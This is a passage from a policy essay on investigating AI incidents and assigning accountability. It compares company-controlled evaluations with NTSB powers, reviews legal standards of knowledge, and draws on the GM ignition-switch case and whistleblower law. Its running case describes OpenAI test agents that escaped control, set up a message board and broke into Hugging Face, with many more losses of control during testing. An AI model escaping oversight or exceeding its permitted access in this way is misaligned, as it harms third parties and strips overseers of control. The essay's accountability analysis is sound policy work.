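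These pilots at OpenAI were designed to assess models and safeguards, not to investigate accidents. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people who spent four months inside the company studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. An assessor already on site when something goes wrong could still preserve a lot of evidence that would otherwise be lost.

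All of these schemes depend on staff feeling free to talk. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, claim in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and the three deny having leaked information to the press. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees deciding how frankly to answer an assessor's questions will probably have noticed them.

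### What a safety board can demand

After a plane crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has legal power to enter the site, inspect any related records, and summon witnesses to testify under oath. If a company refuses, the NTSB can ask a federal court to enforce its demand. AI has no equivalent body. The NTSB investigates transport accidents, so it could examine a robotaxi crash but not the Hugging Face break-in.

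| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Agreed with OpenAI | METR, within its remit on risks, incidents and practices | Agreed with OpenAI | The Board |
| Records | Data that OpenAI supplied | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can use | Selected material; OpenAI decides on further requests by Transluce | Any records related to the accident |
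| Staff | Nine researchers, voluntarily | Anthropic encourages staff to talk | Apollo needs confirmation or independent proof to publish what staff tell it | Witnesses must testify if summoned |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Anthropic can redact fixed categories | OpenAI can request redactions | The Board decides, within legal limits on trade secrets |

The NTSB also relies on companies' knowledge. It lets manufacturers and operators join an investigation as "parties" that supply technical experts, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the analysis itself. In April 2018 the Board removed Tesla as a party to the investigation of a fatal crash in California because the company had published information about it too early. The Board could still demand the car's data. An outside evaluator that fell out with an AI company would lose both the company's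 help and access to its data.

The strongest argument for letting the companies control access is speed. METR and Redwood published 28 days after agreeing on their questions with OpenAI. The NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Most AI companies would have replaced their models several times in that period. A company that wants to help can also do things no court would think to order. OpenAI raised the limit on how fast METR could process data with its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, which made it possible to search transcripts far too long for three people to read.

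The other argument is confidentiality. Anthropic points out that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. A company may show an evaluator more if it knows the details won't reach its competitors.

The drawback is that outsiders often cannot check the result. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the basis for its redactions to a METR report on how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers then have to trust METR's own account of whether the redactions mattered. They have some reason to trust it, since METR accepted in its *Review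 of the "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An investigation can protect a company's secrets without the company controlling it. US law restricts the NTSB from publishing trade secrets but not from seeing them, and the Board can still disclose them where public safety requires it, after giving the company a chance to comment. An AI investigator could work under similar rules. Company control isn't needed for speed either, since evaluators could start work by invitation within days while a public body with legal powers pursued the slower questions.

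## Liability, silence and who may read the record

The warning record proposed above would be very useful to anyone suing the company, because a lawyer could read it aloud to a jury. Staff who fear this may write less down, phone instead of emailing, or keep bad news from senior people so that those people can later say they never heard it. Requiring the record could therefore leave investigators with fewer warnings to find.

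Wei and Heim, citing 2023 research on cybersecurity by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, note that firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep less documentation. How far AI companies would do the same depends partly on whether the law rewards them for not knowing.

### How the law treats not knowing

*Actual knowledge* means that a person was really aware of a fact. In *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), a former Intel employee sued over how the company's retirement plans had invested his money. His claim would have been too late if he had gained "actual knowledge" of the investments more than three years before suing. Intel had given him the relevant documents online, but he testified that he did not remember reading them. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that receiving a document does not prove that a person knows what is in it, though records of what he had viewed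 on screen could help prove that he knew. This standard gives an executive some reason to leave an alarming email unopened.

*Constructive knowledge* is what someone should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker made ill by asbestos. The court held the manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. They had to keep up with the science and test their own products, so failing to look for dangers did not protect them from liability.

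*Wilful blindness* covers people who suspect the truth and avoid confirming it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a French firm's deep fryer, then hired an American lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. He found none, but the US Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known about the patent. The Court held that a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manager who tells staff to stop sending alerts because the alerts might be true could meet both conditions, but one who is merely disorganised would not.

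Under the doctrine of *collective knowledge*, a court adds together what different employees know to decide what the company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the reports the law required. An appeals court upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts. The court approved a jury instruction that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. Splitting up information doesn't help a company under this rule. But other courts have limited it. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let jurors combine innocent pieces of knowledge into proof that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

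*Directors' oversight duties* under Delaware law include setting up a way for the board to hear about serious problems and responding to red flags that reach it. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Managers had received reports of listeria and poor hygiene, but the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety and no sign that managers had passed the reports on. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors for failing to set up any board-level system to hear about such problems. In 2021 a Delaware court let Boeing shareholders pursue a claim that directors had failed to respond properly after the first 737 MAX crash.

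Delaware's rule gives directors a good reason to keep records. The state's courts rarely second-guess directors who considered a danger in good faith but decided poorly, so minutes that record why a board dismissed a warning protect the board better than minutes that don't mention the warning.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped.

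"Ignored or missed" covers both dismissed and unseen warnings. The state may not have to choose between them, because California's Unfair Competition Law generally does not require proof of intent. The difference could still affect the penalty, since judges must consider how wilful the misconduct was. It could also affect the state's other claim, that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, because in a 2017 lead paint case California judges looked closely at whether the manufacturers had actually known of the hazard.

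The table applies each standard to one fact from OpenAI's account: in early July, the leaders of its incident response did not know about the agents' message board. No court has ruled on any of this.

| Standard | What a court would ask | Would the leaders' ignorance help? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Did this person know? | Yes, it would help those leaders |
| Constructive knowledge | Would a competent developer have found out? | No |
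| Wilful blindness | Did they suspect it and avoid checking? | Yes, unless they had avoided the news on purpose |
| Collective knowledge | Did employees know enough between them? | Not much, because other staff had seen the board |
| Directors' oversight | Did the board have a way to hear about such problems? | No; it might suggest a weak reporting system |

The two employees' emails to executives about poor monitoring would help California a great deal, but the state could make its argument without them. OpenAI had publicly warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and had itself switched off safeguards for the tests. Both facts would still be true if OpenAI had discouraged such emails, as a cynical lawyer might conclude it should have.

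It is also easier to call the attack "entirely foreseeable" in November than it would have been in June. The state would have to show what OpenAI could have predicted before the attack, and so far it has little evidence. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is right, the state does not have the June ticket or the staff chats that might explain why the test continued. The complaint also says OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's own August report says its responders discovered it first.

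Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI told California it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The two numbers may count different kinds of events, but the gap is a good reason to ask for the full list.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants an order to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, but they could be much larger if it counted every misled customer. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit singled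 it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

A private suit depends more directly on knowledge. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29 under a California hacking law that applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group also relies on a law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI autonomously caused the harm. That law may stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it does not obviously prove that OpenAI knew what they were doing. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the nonprofit therefore also alleges that the company knew its agents were running amok. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

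Collective knowledge could be decisive here, since a court might add together what different employees knew. One team had seen agents on the internet, and the on-call staff had found the message board. But nobody has shown that any employee knew before July 20 that agents were inside Hugging Face.

### What General Motors' executives did not know

Habits at General Motors (GM) discouraged written warnings for years, and the company was slow to recall cars with a dangerous defect. In February 2014 it began recalling small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This cut the engine and meant the airbags might not open in a crash. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His 325-page report covered 11 years of missteps and a defect linked to at least 13 deaths (Insurance Journal,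 2014).

Valukas found that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, and other top executives did not know about the switch until December 2013, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). On this account, the warnings had not been passed up to them.

The levels below are harder to label. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*, which draws on New York Times reporting, quotes Valukas's complaint that the switch went through an "astonishing number of committees" but that "determining the identity of any actual decision-maker was impenetrable". Barra described a "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody meant to carry out. Some staff took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. An investigator could therefore establish that a committee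 had discussed the switch and still not know whether anyone had made a decision.

Some people doubt that the top executives were ignorant. Laura Christian, whose daughter died in a Chevrolet Cobalt, told reporters that she still wondered whether GM's leaders had known. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, objected that Valukas had left out a May 2004 decision in which GM's senior recall committees accepted that stalling alone justified recalling some other vehicles. The decision doesn't prove that the committees knew about the Cobalt, but it makes it harder to believe that GM's managers thought stalling was only an inconvenience. Valukas was chairman of Jenner & Block, one of GM's outside law firms, so his report has the same weakness as the one Cruise commissioned.

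Ignorance helped GM's executives more than it helped the company. Barra kept her job, while GM dismissed 15 employees. In May 2014, under a *Consent Order* (2014) with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, GM admitted reporting the defect too late and agreed to pay $35 million, the legal maximum. In 2015 it paid another $900 million to settle a criminal case. Managers may gain from a silence that costs their employer a lot of money. The objection that companies will choose silence overlooks this because it treats a company as one person.

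The law also gave GM room to delay. Manufacturers must notify the regulator within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety, so a company whose committee is still deliberating can argue that the deadline hasn't started. According to NHTSA (2014), a GM team met on December 17, 2013, did not agree to report the defect, and did not meet again until January 31. The maximum fine was also low, because the law capped it at $35 million, or about $16 a car. Without the cap, a fine of up to $7,000 for each of the 2.19 million vehicles, which counted as separate violations, could have totaled about $15.3 billion.

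### The words GM told its staff to avoid

GM's staff also wrote warnings in language that hid the danger. A draft of a 2005 bulletin about the ignition problem warned that cars could "stall". GM left that word out of the version it sent to dealers and the regulator, as CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports.

In January 2008 GM gave engineers a presentation that recommended this habit. The regulator attached it to its Consent Order. The slides list dozens of "judgment words" to avoid in reports and presentations. Some are colourful, such as "Kevorkianesque", "rolling sarcophagus" and "you're toast". Others are ordinary words that anyone describing a hazard would need, including "dangerous", "defect", "failed", "problem" and "safety". ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* gives some of the replacements, including "issue,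 condition, matter" for "problem" and "does not perform to design" for "defect".

Part of the advice was good. "Visible crack 25mm long" gives an engineer more information than "failed", and staff were also told in the slides to make sure that product risks were "addressed and closed out". GM had reviewed ten weeks of safety comments from employees who drove company cars, and judged that 34% contained inappropriate language. It rejected "This is a safety and security issue", for example, and preferred a comment that described exactly how long the windscreen wipers ran before they stopped.

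An engineer needs the detail about the wipers, but a senior manager may not know what it implies and also needs to be told in writing that the driver could lose sight of the road. GM's guidance let employees report measurements but discouraged them from writing down such judgements, so a reader could receive an accurate message without learning why it mattered.

The slides give the reason openly. They advise staff to imagine their words in a newspaper or on television, and show headlines about other carmakers whose memos came out in court. Companies that record warnings should ask for both a measurement and a plain statement of what could go wrong, and their lawyers should not edit either one.

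The regulator's settlement partly did this. GM had to disavow parts of the word guidance and train staff to discuss defects openly. It had to protect employees who reported safety concerns, and inform the people who decide on recalls "in a reasonably expeditious manner". It could no longer postpone a recall meeting because engineers had not found the exact cause. These duties outlast the rest of the order, which has a three-year term. Together they make leaving a decision-maker uninformed a breach of the agreement, which is more useful than a rule that only punishes decision-makers who knew.

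### Protecting the people who report

Aviation uses limited immunity to reduce the fear of reporting mistakes. A US pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents, and pilots who have broken the rules in the past five years. Wei and Heim say NASA has received more than two million reports since the 1970s, and they attribute pilots' trust to both the immunity and NASA's lack of regulatory power.

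But NASA removes the names, so an investigator could not use such reports to establish who warned whom. They could show that pilots keep misreading a chart, but not that an airline's safety director ignored three complaints about it.

The aviation model has also transferred poorly to railroads. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined a similar scheme run by NASA, and that some later left. AI companies may resemble railroads more than airlines, because they compete fiercely over information and most of their staff lack the unions that help run some aviation programmes.

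A 2001 Danish law required air traffic controllers to report incidents, protected those who reported within 72 hours from punishment, and made it an offence to breach their confidentiality. Naviair, the state air traffic company, received more than 900 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Immunity probably helped, but reporting had also become compulsory and Naviair had campaigned to persuade its staff, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from each change.

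Most other evidence is weaker. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measured what physicians expected to do, and they would benefit from that protection. Fear of being identified also persists in anonymous systems, so legal protection may not be enough to get people to report.

### What confidentiality costs injured people

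US hospitals have the kind of protection those physicians wanted. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes the reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization confidential. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain them, and prosecutors can do so only in narrow circumstances. The Act does not cover the patient's medical record or information that exists separately from the reporting system.

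This protects the hospital as well as the nurse who wrote the report. In 2004, Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of harmful medical incidents. When the family of a woman with severe brain damage asked for such records, the hospital argued that the federal Act overrode that right. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court rejected the argument for reports that state law required. A family in a state without such rules might not have received any of these records.

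The GM case shows how keeping a company's safety records confidential could harm people outside it. After Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in 2010, her parents sued. Their expert compared switches from different years and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number, and in April 2013 their lawyer questioned the engineer responsible under oath. This evidence helped force the recall the following year. If a confidentiality law had covered GM's engineering files, the Meltons might have lost their case and other drivers might have kept the faulty switch. Wei and Heim also note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep defects from the public.

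Openness may cost companies less than they fear. The University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation in the early 2000s. A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that new malpractice claims then fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but it did not cause the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers expect. This may not reassure a company facing one enormous claim from a government.

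A sensible AI law would protect employees who report in good faith from dismissal and personal penalties. It could keep the company's later analysis of its mistakes out of court, but not the original alert, the timestamps or the recorded decision. Otherwise a company could hide an old email by attaching it to a confidential report. US accident investigations already work roughly like this. Plaintiffs in a damages case cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions, but they can use its investigators' factual findings.

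### Making silence more expensive

Another reply is to penalise a missing record. US auditors must keep their working papers for years and can go to prison if they deliberately fail to do so. An AI law could similarly fine a company that has a severe alert on file but no recorded decision about it.

A fine for missing records has to be large enough to outweigh what a company saves by writing nothing. Suppose that a written warning would add $100 million to the damages if the danger came true, and that the chance of this is 1%. Writing nothing then saves the company $1 million on average. If inspectors find 5% of missing records, the fine has to exceed $20 million ($1 million divided by 0.05). If they find half, it has to exceed $2 million. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation under SB 53, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), and the law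 does not require developers to record why they dismissed a warning.

So raising the chance of detection is better than relying on huge fines. Detection is fairly easy for automated alerts, because the monitoring tool creates its own entry and an inspector can look for entries with no decision. It is nearly impossible for a worry that somebody mentions over lunch. The calculation also leaves out the best reason to write a warning down, which is that someone may read it and prevent the harm.

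The duty also has to be clear. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that exploited vague rules about which defect documents to hand over, partly by denying that problems involved safety. They also cite a study of data breach laws. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

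Using roles instead of names protects junior staff from journalists and online abuse. A public report can refer to "the on-call responder" while a sealed list connects the role to a person. Leaving out names does little to protect the company, which is equally liable either way. It also doesn't protect senior people, since anyone can look up who the chief strategy officer is. Identifying them is acceptable, because someone with the power to stop a dangerous activity should expect to answer for the decision. In the Tumbler Ridge dispute, the two sides disagree about who decided not to report the account to the police.

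### Two channels, with different readers

In a paper in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI conference, Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both learning and accountability may need a separate system for each. Their framework has seven dimensions, which the table fills in for missed warnings. The entries are one possible design and do not come from Wei and Heim.

| Dimension | Channel for learning | Channel for accountability |
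|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Find dangers early | Establish who was responsible |
| Who reports to whom | Staff, to a body that cannot fine anyone | The company, to its regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, security and rights | The same |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazards and near misses | Serious harm, with the earlier warnings |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Anonymity | Confidential: the body knows the name but does not share it | Names to the regulator, roles to the public |
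| What happens next | Lessons go to other developers | Audits, penalties and publication |

Confidential reports are better than anonymous ones in the learning channel because someone must be able to ask the reporter questions. Keeping the channels separate also creates a problem if an employee reports a near miss confidentially and the same fault later kills someone, because the regulator will want that report. The learning body could confirm that a warning existed and when it arrived, and leave the investigator to find the company's own copy.

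The public, the regulator and an investigator do not need the same version of the record, or need it at the same time.

| Reader | What they should see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | What happened, whether anyone had given warning, and the outcome at each level, by role | A short notice within weeks; the rest after the investigation |
| The regulator | The company's first report, then every linked warning record | Within days, then within about 60 days |
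| An investigator | Original alerts, messages, names and system logs, without redactions | At once |
| Injured people and their lawyers | The original warnings, decisions and reasons, with other customers' details removed | When a court orders it, without waiting for the final report |

Some delay in publication is justified. Details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and witnesses may adjust their memories to fit what they read. The National Transportation Safety Board never publishes cockpit voice recordings, but it releases transcripts of the relevant parts, usually when it makes most of its factual reports public. An AI regulator could likewise withhold full staff chats and publish the relevant parts when it releases its factual reports.

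California plans to disclose much less. From January 2027, the state will publish anonymised annual summaries of critical safety incidents, according to National Law Review. Readers may still guess which company was involved because there are so few large developers. The summaries need not mention earlier warnings.

### When staff are the only source

People outside OpenAI know about the employees' emails and the staff who wanted to call the Canadian police because insiders talked to reporters. A company has little reason to volunteer that it dismissed a warning, and the decision-maker may have left no note. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June, alleges that the company disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside it (Florida Attorney General). Proving such a claim usually requires the documents or testimony from the people who wrote them.

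SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report serious safety risks or breaches of the law, and lets those who win a case recover their lawyers' fees. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting. They must give each person who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses.

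Sharing reports with directors is the most valuable part. It lets a warning reach the board even if a manager would rather not pass it up, and makes it harder for the board to claim it didn't know in a case like *Marchand*. The monthly update also gives the employee evidence, since a company that replies "we reviewed this and will take no action" has put in writing that it dismissed the warning.

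Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The Act's protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and leave out contractors. An engineer who comes across a strange message board while fixing something else might not qualify. Other California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but the engineer may not know of any law that an agent breaks by reaching the internet during a test.

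The subject matter is also narrow. Unless the developer has broken the Act itself, the danger must arise from a catastrophic risk, under the same demanding definition that the Act's reporting rules use. The employees who worried about monitoring at OpenAI might have struggled to show that. A better law would cover anyone who works on the system, including contractors, and any reasonable belief that a safeguard is failing.

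Anonymous reports are harder to use. An investigator who reads "my manager ignored this in May" needs to know which manager, and the details that identify the manager may also identify the writer. Software that lets the investigator and the writer exchange messages without revealing the writer's name can help, as can an independent lawyer who knows the name and keeps it secret.

The channel is also slow. If a member of the team that saw OpenAI's agents on the internet around May 26 had used it that day, the first update would have been due in late June. The directors might not have seen the report until late August, more than six weeks after the agents got into Hugging Face.
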